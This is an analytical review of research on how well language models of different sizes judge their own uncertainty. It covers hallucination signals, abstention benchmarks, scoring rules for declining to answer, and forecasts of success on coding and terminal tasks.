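In Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy and both kinds of disagreement rose sharply at the first fabrication in an answer. Entropy lost half of that increase within one token, while the disagreement took three to five. For example, a model that makes up a birthplace may be uncertain when it generates the name of the town, but once the name is there, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. A program that checks confidence only at the end of the sentence would miss that uncertainty.

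Later fabrications gave even less warning. Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy for unsupported claims and compared the first in a run with those that came directly after it:

| Parameters | First fabrication | Fabrications that follow | Number that follow for each first one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 6.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 3.7 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 3.0 |
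| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 2.2 |

Fabrications that followed an earlier one had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than first fabrications, so a detector with a fixed threshold would miss more of them. Semantic entropy was also lower for the larger models' fabrications, which fits the idea that their errors look more confident. But the comparison leaves out supported claims. If semantic entropy falls just as fast with model size on those, a larger model's errors would be no harder to separate from its right answers. The last column, based on the paper's counts, shows that a first fabrication led to six more on average in the smallest model and about two in the 8-billion-parameter model. This is also evidence against the claim in the paper's title.

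Chakrabarti argues that no detector based only on the model's own probabilities can measure the risk, because the risk depends on a second model. That is true by definition, but such a detector might still predict the risk from signs that correlate with it. Tan and colleagues' classifiers used a single model's internal activations to catch many consistent errors.

Chakrabarti also changed the models' output to test whether risk causes later errors. As a model wrote, he made tokens less likely if the reference model's disagreement about them was far from the average, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models, which is good evidence that some of these errors can be avoided without adding knowledge to the small model. But the method needs a stronger model running alongside at every step, and he presents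 it as an upper limit on what such control could achieve.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and no person checked a sample of the verifier's judgments. The stronger model can be wrong too, and if both models share a misconception, they would disagree little where a plausible error is most dangerous. The models also answered without reasoning first. The results therefore apply best to long factual answers from ordinary chat models.

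### Whether small models are worse

The Llama models in Michael and colleagues' study allow the most direct comparison, with the same questions, the same prompt and two sizes of one release:

| Questions | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Confidence, 8B | Confidence, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reading comprehension | 84% | 92% | 86% | 86% |
| True-or-false trivia | 69% | 79% | 86% | 91% |
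| Logic puzzles | 34% | 38% | 89% | 90% |

The puzzles come from the admission test for US law schools. In some, the solver must pick the schedule that meets a list of conditions, and a schedule that breaks only one looks much like a correct one. Both models were more confident on the puzzles than on the reading questions, even though they were right more than twice as often on the latter. GPT-4o was also more confident on the puzzles (86%) than on the reading questions (79%), although it solved only 36% of the puzzles and got 93% of the reading questions right. There were only 86 puzzles, but gaps of around 50 points between confidence and accuracy are far too large to be due to chance.

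Large models therefore also give plausible wrong answers with high confidence. A larger chat model makes fewer of these errors, but its confidence in the ones it does make is not noticeably lower. Users of a small model see a greater number of confident mistakes because it gets more questions wrong.

The evidence on reasoning models is less certain. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at least 95% of the puzzles, so the puzzles provide almost no evidence of how confident these models are when they fail. Humanity's Last Exam is harder than such models can reliably handle, and GPT-5 appears to have been about 75% confident on it while answering a quarter of the questions correctly. GPT-5 mini seems to have been less accurate and more confident than GPT-5, as o4-mini was compared with o3. If these two OpenAI pairs are typical, smaller reasoning models do have a disadvantage on the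 hardest questions, but so far it has appeared only in their average confidence. Neither comparison includes an AUROC, so the smaller models could still be just as good at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

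## Whether smaller models decline to answer

Most users never see a confidence score. Unless a developer has set a threshold on that score, a bad answer reaches them whenever the model doesn't decline. A model can show clear signs of doubt and still answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it guessed at Kalai's birthday.

Researchers use two kinds of question to test whether a model declines when it should. Some questions have no answer as posed, because they rest on a false premise or leave out a fact needed to answer them. Any model should decline these, however much it knows, so a model can pass by reading carefully. Other questions have an answer, but the model being tested gets it wrong. Only this second kind directly tests whether a model knows its own limits, because whether it should decline depends on what it knows.

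### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, somebody asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern facts that changed after the model's training. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, points out the problem or asks for the missing detail.

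The main measure is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions on which the model abstains}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}.$$

A model could reach 100% by declining everything, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so the models seldom declined questions they should have answered. The table gives averages over the datasets, with accuracy on the answerable questions for comparison.

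| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 | 8 billion | 75% | 51% |
| Tülu 3 | 70 billion | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 32 billion | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 78% | 66% |
| R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 70 billion | 81% | 46% |

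In Llama 3.1, abstention recall rose by two points from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion one. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that scale does little to improve abstention. But the larger of the two Tülu 3 models, which were trained from Llama 3.1 base models with the same public recipe, scored 15 points higher than the smaller. It was also 14 points ahead after each of the two earlier stages of that recipe. The conclusion therefore holds for Meta's own assistant training but not for every recipe. Perhaps Meta's training taught even its smallest model to decline, while the Tülu recipe depended more on the ability of the base model.

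Small differences in the table mean little because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the replies, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Its prompt also included whether abstention was the right response, which could have biased its labels on borderline replies.

Whether models declined to answer depended far more on the kind of question than on model size. They declined nearly all of one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost none of the medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details.

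Reasoning training made models much less likely to decline questions they should have declined. The two reasoning models in the table have recall 20 and 28 points below the models they were built from. (The paper's headline drop of 24% is the average of these, in percentage points.) Their written reasoning often contained doubts, but they still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed the same or fell. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, so reasoning models don't always have low recall.

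The best evidence on newer models comes from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), which tested 14 models in August 2026 with reasoning switched off. Its 3,000 questions are split equally among invented people, places and works; events after the model's training; obscure but true facts; and documents with the answer blacked out. The questions about obscure facts can be answered, so the overall scores mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

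Şenol and colleagues report how often each model declined or hedged, and how often it avoided stating a plain falsehood. The other columns below follow from those two figures, and the last gives wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't plainly right.

| Model | Declined or hedged | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of replies not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (small) | 86% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
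| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini (small) | 28% | 7% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (small) | 28% | 9% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% | 57% |
| Nova Micro (small) | 44% | 3% | 53% | 55% |
| Nova Pro | 44% | 7% | 49% | 52% |

The smaller model made up answers more often than the larger one at OpenAI, slightly more often at Amazon and less often at Anthropic. The differences between vendors are much larger than these differences within each vendor, but some of the gap between vendors comes from errors in the scoring program. Human coders checked 560 replies and found that the program had missed many abstentions. It underestimated how often models abstained by about 14 points on average, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still ranked first when the researchers used the human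 labels.

Nearly all the models noticed when a document lacked the answer. They declined to answer 96.6% of the questions when the researchers had blacked out the relevant text, and answered 99.2% correctly once the researchers restored it. The word "REDACTED" marked each gap, which made the gaps easier to notice than the missing patient details in the medical questions. Models that did well on this test didn't necessarily do well on questions about things that don't exist. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first of 14 models on the documents but tenth on the invented names. A developer who wants a small model to answer only from supplied documents should therefore test that separately.

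### Repetition and fabrication in older models

Two studies from 2024 suggested that larger models are worse at declining. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger models and those trained more heavily to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible, including some errors that human checkers missed.

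In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison with Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes trained on the same data. Their prompts began lists that the models couldn't complete correctly, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five, or 25 manga by an artist who doesn't exist. Small models mostly repeated the same items, while larger ones gave more correct items but also invented more. For the made-up subjects, invented items rose from about 15% of the list in models below 1 billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones.

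None of the Pythia models declined to answer, so the smaller ones were no more careful than the larger ones, though their failures were easier to see. The prompts left little room for declining, because these were base models, which continue whatever text they are given. Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompts and added examples of stopping instead of inventing, but the models kept fabricating. The exception was the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B, which more often ended its list early or changed the subject.

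Later results show no consistent tendency for larger models to decline less. Llama 3.1 abstains on about two thirds of AbstentionBench at all three sizes, and in Şenol and colleagues' study, whether larger models decline more or less depends on the vendor. Training assistants to decline has become common since Pythia, and it seems to have weakened the earlier pattern.

### Answerable questions and blanket caution

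Small models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's post on hallucinations compares two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one correct answer each. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

The lower error rate doesn't by itself show that gpt-5-thinking-mini is better at identifying questions it would get wrong. Deleting about half of o4-mini's answers at random would also roughly halve its error rate, without any self-knowledge. Out of 100 questions, it would lose 12 right answers and be left with about 12 right and 36 wrong.

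The newer model clearly lost fewer right answers than that, unless it also knew much more to begin with. To find out how well it chose, one would have to know what it would have answered on the 52 questions it declined. Let $x$ be the number of those it would have got right if forced to guess. Zong and colleagues' $J$, the share of wrong guesses withheld minus the share of right guesses withheld, is then

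$$J = \frac{52-x}{78-x} - \frac{x}{22+x}.$$

If $x$ is 2, which would match the model's knowledge to o4-mini's, $J$ is 0.57 and the model chose well when to answer. If $x$ is 10, $J$ is 0.31. If $x$ is 24, $J$ is 0 and the model chose no better than chance. All three values of $x$ fit the published percentages. The two models' similar accuracy makes a low $x$ more plausible, but we could only determine $x$ by forcing the model to guess on the questions it declined.

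AA-Omniscience, a factual test by the company Artificial Analysis, has the same limitation. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%. Applying this measure to the SimpleQA figures gives 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. In the first AA-Omniscience results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model, although larger Claude models got more questions right. Haiku may have recognised the gaps in its knowledge unusually well, or it may have been more likely to decline whether or not it knew the answer.

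Zong and colleagues collected forced guesses from three small or low-cost models on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. With an ordinary prompt, the models answered 96% to 99.9% of the questions. The researchers then tried two prompts meant to encourage the models to abstain. In the simple prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain. In the full prompt, they asked the model to state its confidence, offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining, and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

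| Model | Prompt | Answered | Errors among answers | Wrong guesses withheld | Right guesses withheld | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Simple | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | Full | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Simple | 70% | 33% | 47% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Full | 71% | 32% | 50% | 12% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | Simple | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
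| Llama 3 8B | Full | 45% | 52% | 69% | 20% | 0.49 |

Error rates alone are a poor way to rank these results. GPT-5 mini made fewer errors with the simple prompt, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama had the lowest error rate in the table, 12%, but it answered only about one question in 500.

With the full prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest $J$ of the three. Its confidence scores alone would have given a $J$ of 0.28 at the same coverage, so the payoffs and principles made a real difference. This is good evidence that a small model can choose sensibly which questions to decline. However, Llama also had the most wrong answers, and wrong answers from weak models tend to be easier to recognise. More than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

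All three models should have declined more often under the prompt's scoring. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and declining earned 0.4, so answering had the higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 70%. The answers they gave were right 48% to 68% of the time, so declining every question would have scored higher than any of the three models did.

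### Following a stated penalty

Those results raise the question of whether the stated scores affect a small model's decision to answer at all. Kalai and colleagues' rule is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold $t$. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gave this rule to four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, and to other models of up to 32 billion. In Moon's version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, which gives the same threshold as a penalty for errors. The questions came from PopQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

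Moon also tried adding one line that told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the average abstention rate of the 12 main versions from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold had almost no effect on that rate. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each of several finished models abstained.

| Model | No rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ | $t = 0.5$, with "I abstain" line | $t = 0.9$, with "I abstain" line |
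|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 5 | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 37 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12 | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 90 | 89 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |

A model that followed the rule would never abstain less at a 90% threshold than at 50%, and would normally abstain more. Without the extra line, the 12 main versions abstained 5.5 points less on average at the higher threshold. With it, they abstained 0.8 points less. Even without any rule, the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%. The models were responding to the offer of a way to avoid answering rather than to the penalty for a mistake.

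Larger models did no better here, at least up to 32 billion parameters. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon's four finished models, tested on similar questions, did not detectably do so. Frontier models may be better at following a scoring rule, but they differ from Moon's models in training as well as size.

At a 75% threshold, without the extra line, all 12 main versions scored worse than a program that always abstains. OLMo 2 32B scored better, but that could just reflect greater knowledge, because a model that gets more questions right loses less by answering too many.

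Moon also checked whether the models could compare a given probability with the threshold. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4, also with 14 billion parameters, reached 0.31. In three model families, the larger model scored higher. Yet even Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 hardly changed how often they abstained in response to the threshold when deciding whether to give their own answers.

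With the extra line and a threshold of 50%, the main versions answered about 7% of the questions and were right on 82% of those. They would have been right on about 47% if forced to answer every question, so the answers they chose to give were more likely to be right. But per 100 questions, they gave only about 6 of the roughly 47 right answers they could have given.

Moon then left the decision to an outside program, which recalibrated P(True) and applied the 50% threshold. It let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right, or about 33 right answers per 100 questions. At equal coverage, P(True) wasn't clearly better than the earlier method at choosing which answers to give. The gain came from answering more questions, and it depended on having labelled answers to similar questions. With a calibration learned on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the program did worse on PopQA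 than the models did with the "I abstain" line.

Zong and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5 mini. When the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 1 point to 100, the model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident, up from 70%. But it declined 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% at the lower penalty. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 points to 40 instead increased that share to 78%. Since a right answer earned only 1 point, the model should then have declined every question, but it still answered 68% of those it would have got right.

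### Watching whether the answer changes

If small models are bad at deciding to abstain, a developer can look for other signs of doubt in their behavior. In *Second Guess*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ask a model each multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time. If the model picks the same answer both times, the system keeps it. If the model changes its answer, even to another of the original options, the system treats the question as one the model can't answer.

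The test used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of four datasets. The models rarely chose "I don't know", much as Kadavath and colleagues' models rarely chose "none of the above". But the four models often switched to another answer when their first was wrong. On one hard test, Qwen3-4B changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option.

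On average, the models got 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. The method withheld about 20 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.34. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have withheld about 12 wrong ones and 18 right ones. Asking each model to check its own answer only cut the errors from 40 to 33. The paper's figures imply that this self-check never rejected a right answer in 1,600 attempts. That is hard to believe, so the method's real advantage over the self-check may be larger than reported.

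The method needs one extra query and no access to token probabilities. It helped most where accuracy was lowest, and not at all for Qwen3-4B on a common-sense test where it was already right about 85% of the time. The new option goes in at a random position and can change the letters of the others, so some small models may switch answers because of the layout rather than doubt about the subject. The method also can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested no large models, so it is unknown whether small models reveal their doubt this way more often than large ones.

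### Training models to abstain

Training can make a small model decline far more often, but has been less successful at making it decline the right questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that penalised wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the share of questions it answered fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the version of the training, and the error rate among its answers fell from 43% to between 22% and 31%. Even the best version scored barely above a program that always abstains. In earlier experiments with two 1.7-billion-parameter models, similar training worked much better than ordinary right-or-wrong rewards, but both models still scored slightly below that program. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two thresholds and found that what it had learned was easy to undo. At a threshold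 of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered 1% of the questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered over 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which went from scoring below the always-abstain program to scoring above it. In Tülu 3 8B, the one small model where Kirichenko and colleagues could isolate a stage of reasoning training, that stage did little harm. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered the model's recall from 53% to 51%. Terven and colleagues had more success when they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge the finished answers. On TriviaQA, the copy let through 31% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong, while the original model's calibrated P(True) let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On a second set of questions, which the copy hadn't trained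 on, it still scored below always abstaining.

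## Predicting and recognising success in coding and terminal tasks

In coding and command-line tasks, automated tests determine whether the work is correct. The model has to judge a whole piece of work, which can fail if a single requirement is missed. It can make that judgment before starting, while working, or when reviewing the result.

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether model size matters. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that larger and newer models were generally no better at predicting which programming tasks they would solve. Suvarna and colleagues found that two small models were clearly worse than a frontier model at both predicting and recognising success.

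### Forecasts made before starting

Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They showed a model each task and asked for its percentage chance of solving it in one attempt, warning that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers switched off written reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden text before giving a forecast.

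The researchers tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and ranked those within each family by average score on four tests of general capability, not by size. All the models overestimated their success rate, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure, though several of their models had a higher AUROC than most Claude models. Even the trend among Claude models isn't clear evidence about size, because those models also differ in release date.

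Suvarna and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on longer tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository from the command line. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. The researchers measured whether a model could solve a task at least once in 32 attempts, whether it could pick a successful attempt out of 32, and how well it forecast its success. Each model made its forecasts from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged five estimates.

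| Model | Benchmark | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | 63% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |

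Each average forecast in the table is the success rate plus the overconfidence. The small models' forecasts did respond to difficulty. Tmax-9B's success rate was about 24 points lower on the harder benchmark, and its average forecast was about 22 points lower. For Qwen3.5-9B, the differences were about 20 and 17 points. The older chat models responded much less to difficulty on the life-expectancy questions.

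The forecasts reflected the models' own ability far less than the difficulty of the benchmark. On TBLite, the three models' success rates span 31 points, but their average forecasts span only 9. The small models' forecasts seem to have reflected fairly well which benchmark was harder, but very little of how much worse these models were than GLM-5.2. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor of what a model knows also seemed to reflect general difficulty more than what a particular model knew.

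Because the overconfidence is so stable, a developer could correct much of it. Subtracting each model's overconfidence on TBLite from its forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would leave an average error of 2 or 3 points. But the correction would hold only for the same harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. In a comparison of four harnesses, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on TBLite was 43% with the main experiment's harness and 25% with OpenHands. The forecasting prompt doesn't mention the harness, so the same 80% forecast would be 55 points too high with OpenHands. GLM-5.2's overconfidence is also uncertain, because its success rate with the same harness was 72.8% in the main experiment and 79.7% in the harness comparison. Using the higher figure would cut its overconfidence from 13 points to about 6.

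The Brier scores on TBLite also favour the large model, at 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. However, a forecaster that stated a model's average success rate $a$ for every task would score

$$a(1-a),$$

which is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models did worse than that. Subtracting the average overconfidence $b$ from every forecast lowers the Brier score by $b^2$, to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. After this correction, the small models' forecasts score no better than a constant, and GLM-5.2's score only slightly better.

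Suvarna and colleagues' results show that small models' forecasts are too high, but the forecasts could still rank the tasks usefully. The paper doesn't report an AUROC, so it doesn't show whether small models are worse at separating the tasks they will solve from those they will fail.

### Why the two studies differ on size

The two studies disagree partly because they use different measures. Barkan and colleagues base their main conclusion about larger models on AUROC, while Suvarna and colleagues base theirs on overconfidence and the Brier score. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B's overconfidence was 25 points higher than GLM-5.2's, but its success rate was 31 points lower, which more than accounts for the difference. Both studies could be right if small models make larger errors in their average forecast but rank tasks about as well as large ones.

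This can't be the whole explanation, because Barkan and colleagues also measured overconfidence and found no trend in two of their three families. The range of models probably matters too. Suvarna and colleagues compared models at the two ends of the scale, whose success rates differed by up to 41 points. On BigCodeBench, by contrast, the original set of models all solved 271 tasks and all failed another 193, so about 41% of the tasks didn't distinguish between them. When models differ less in ability, differences in how readily they state high confidence can hide an effect of size.

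The tasks also differ. A BigCodeBench task is to write one function from a full specification, while a terminal task can take dozens of commands, and a forecaster has to allow for mistakes at each one. A proper test would run several sizes of one model family on the same long tasks and report both overconfidence and AUROC.

### Ratings of effort and ability

Confidence may also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, translation and social reasoning. The open models ranged from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as its own ability, how much effort the task took and how pleasant it was. The researchers reversed the effort scale, so that low effort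 counted as a prediction of success.

Ratings of effort and ability predicted failure better than ratings of confidence in most of the models. On average, the best rating for each model beat confidence by about 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on task difficulty and whether the model was open or commercial. That overstates the benefit, because the best of the seven ratings was chosen after the results were known, as with Kapikiran and colleagues' nine scoring methods. But effort also improved predictions that already used confidence, more than any other single rating did. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more often the best predictors for recalling facts.

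Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, while confidence ratings were much more weakly and less consistently related to model size. An effort rating that depended only on the task would be the same for every model, so these ratings seem to carry some information about the model's own capacity. The forecasts on terminal tasks mostly lacked that information. Effort ratings also still predicted failure after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for separate ratings of task difficulty. The evidence is modest, though, because larger models might just have learned to describe their work as easier.

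The researchers also treated the ratings as probabilities of success and compared them with accuracy. Effort ratings came closest at nearly every model size. The errors for confidence and ability shrank as models grew on the easier tasks, but on the harder ones confidence stayed far too high even in large models. I expect part of effort's advantage to come from the rating scale, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't inherently mean a 70% chance of success. A model that reports moderate effort will look well calibrated wherever its accuracy is moderate.

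Six of the models also rated themselves before answering and could then decline. Claude 4.5 Sonnet benefited most from reflecting first. It got 32% of its answers right when it could decline but wasn't told to reflect, 35% when it first considered its confidence, and 39% when it considered the effort. For GPT-5.2 mini, a small commercial model, considering effort raised the figure only from 44.8% to 45.7%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell slightly, from 27.4% to 27.0%. The open models gave more informative ratings when they considered effort or ability, but still seldom declined. The smallest open model in this part had 30 billion parameters, so it remains unknown whether a 3-billion-parameter model would benefit.

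### Contracts that punish failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models use their forecasts sensibly and learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its chance of success before each decision, and its earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the prompt.

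The tasks came from the 271 that all the original models had solved and the 193 that they had all failed. The researchers ran all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Every model could therefore solve exactly half of its contracts, which removes the differences in accuracy that complicate most comparisons between models of different sizes. The drawback is that a model could predict every result by recognising which tasks are hard for all models, without knowing anything particular about itself.

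If a model accepts a share $h$ of the solvable contracts and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f = \tfrac{1}{2}(h-f).$$

This is half of the $J$ that Zong and colleagues used to score abstention. Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, declining them all earns nothing, and choosing perfectly earns 50 cents per contract.

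GPT-4.1's forecasts and acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. It had become stricter, but its AUROC didn't improve, which means it was no better at ranking the tasks. Stricter acceptance can raise profit even without better ranking. In a hypothetical case, a model that accepts every contract earns nothing, but if it uses the same forecasts with a threshold that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per contract.

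The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract. More capable models tended to learn better, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. In several smaller models, AUROC fell with experience, so adding a record of past failures to the prompt isn't a dependable way to improve a small model's forecasts. These models may have had trouble with the prompt's length, since by the ninth contract it can contain eight earlier tasks with their solutions. None of the models brought its average forecast down to 50%.

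The decisions mostly followed from the forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit $w$, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold $p$ that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined, and nearly all decisions fell on the expected side. If a model maximises the expected value of some utility $u$, then at the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining:

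$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Rearranging gives the value of the next dollar relative to the last one:

$$\frac{u(w+1)-u(w)}{u(w)-u(w-1)} = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

A threshold of 50% implies that every dollar is worth the same, while a threshold of 70% implies that the next dollar is worth only $0.3/0.7 = 43\%$ as much as the last. Economists call this risk aversion, and all the models showed it. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, and that the inflated forecasts caused the poor results.

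That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The ratio is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1, so any such threshold implies a utility that rises with profit. The model wrote its forecast just before its decision in the same reply, which makes it easier for the two to agree. It was also told to decline any contract it wasn't confident about, which could push the threshold above 50% without any aversion to risk. The payoffs never changed, so the result doesn't conflict with Moon's finding that small models hardly respond to a change in the scoring.

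Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent that could foresee its failures would be more dangerous in a cyberattack, because a failed step can expose the attacker. For now, agents' overconfidence limits that risk.

### Confidence while the work is under way

On a long task, a model can revise its forecast as results come in. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls (commands it runs on the computer), and it estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work. The ten models and settings were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-4o was the weakest, so the experiment included no small models.

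Models usually stayed overconfident even with more information. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call in only four of the ten cases. In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting level. At first, their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which separated these from the tasks they went on to fail. But their confidence gradually rose on the failed tasks too. Several Sonnet models regained some of the lost AUROC when they reflected on the submitted work. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

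In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The main tasks required long web searches, and each model stated its confidence at every step. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. AUROC averaged no more than 0.60 at the halfway point and rose to 0.85 at the last step.

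Li and colleagues attribute the jump to changes of direction. In one run, a model looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador was 70% confident in its first search, then abandoned it and tried another. Its early confidence was in a search that had no bearing on the final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the web-search tests, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, and the average run had 8.5. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it.

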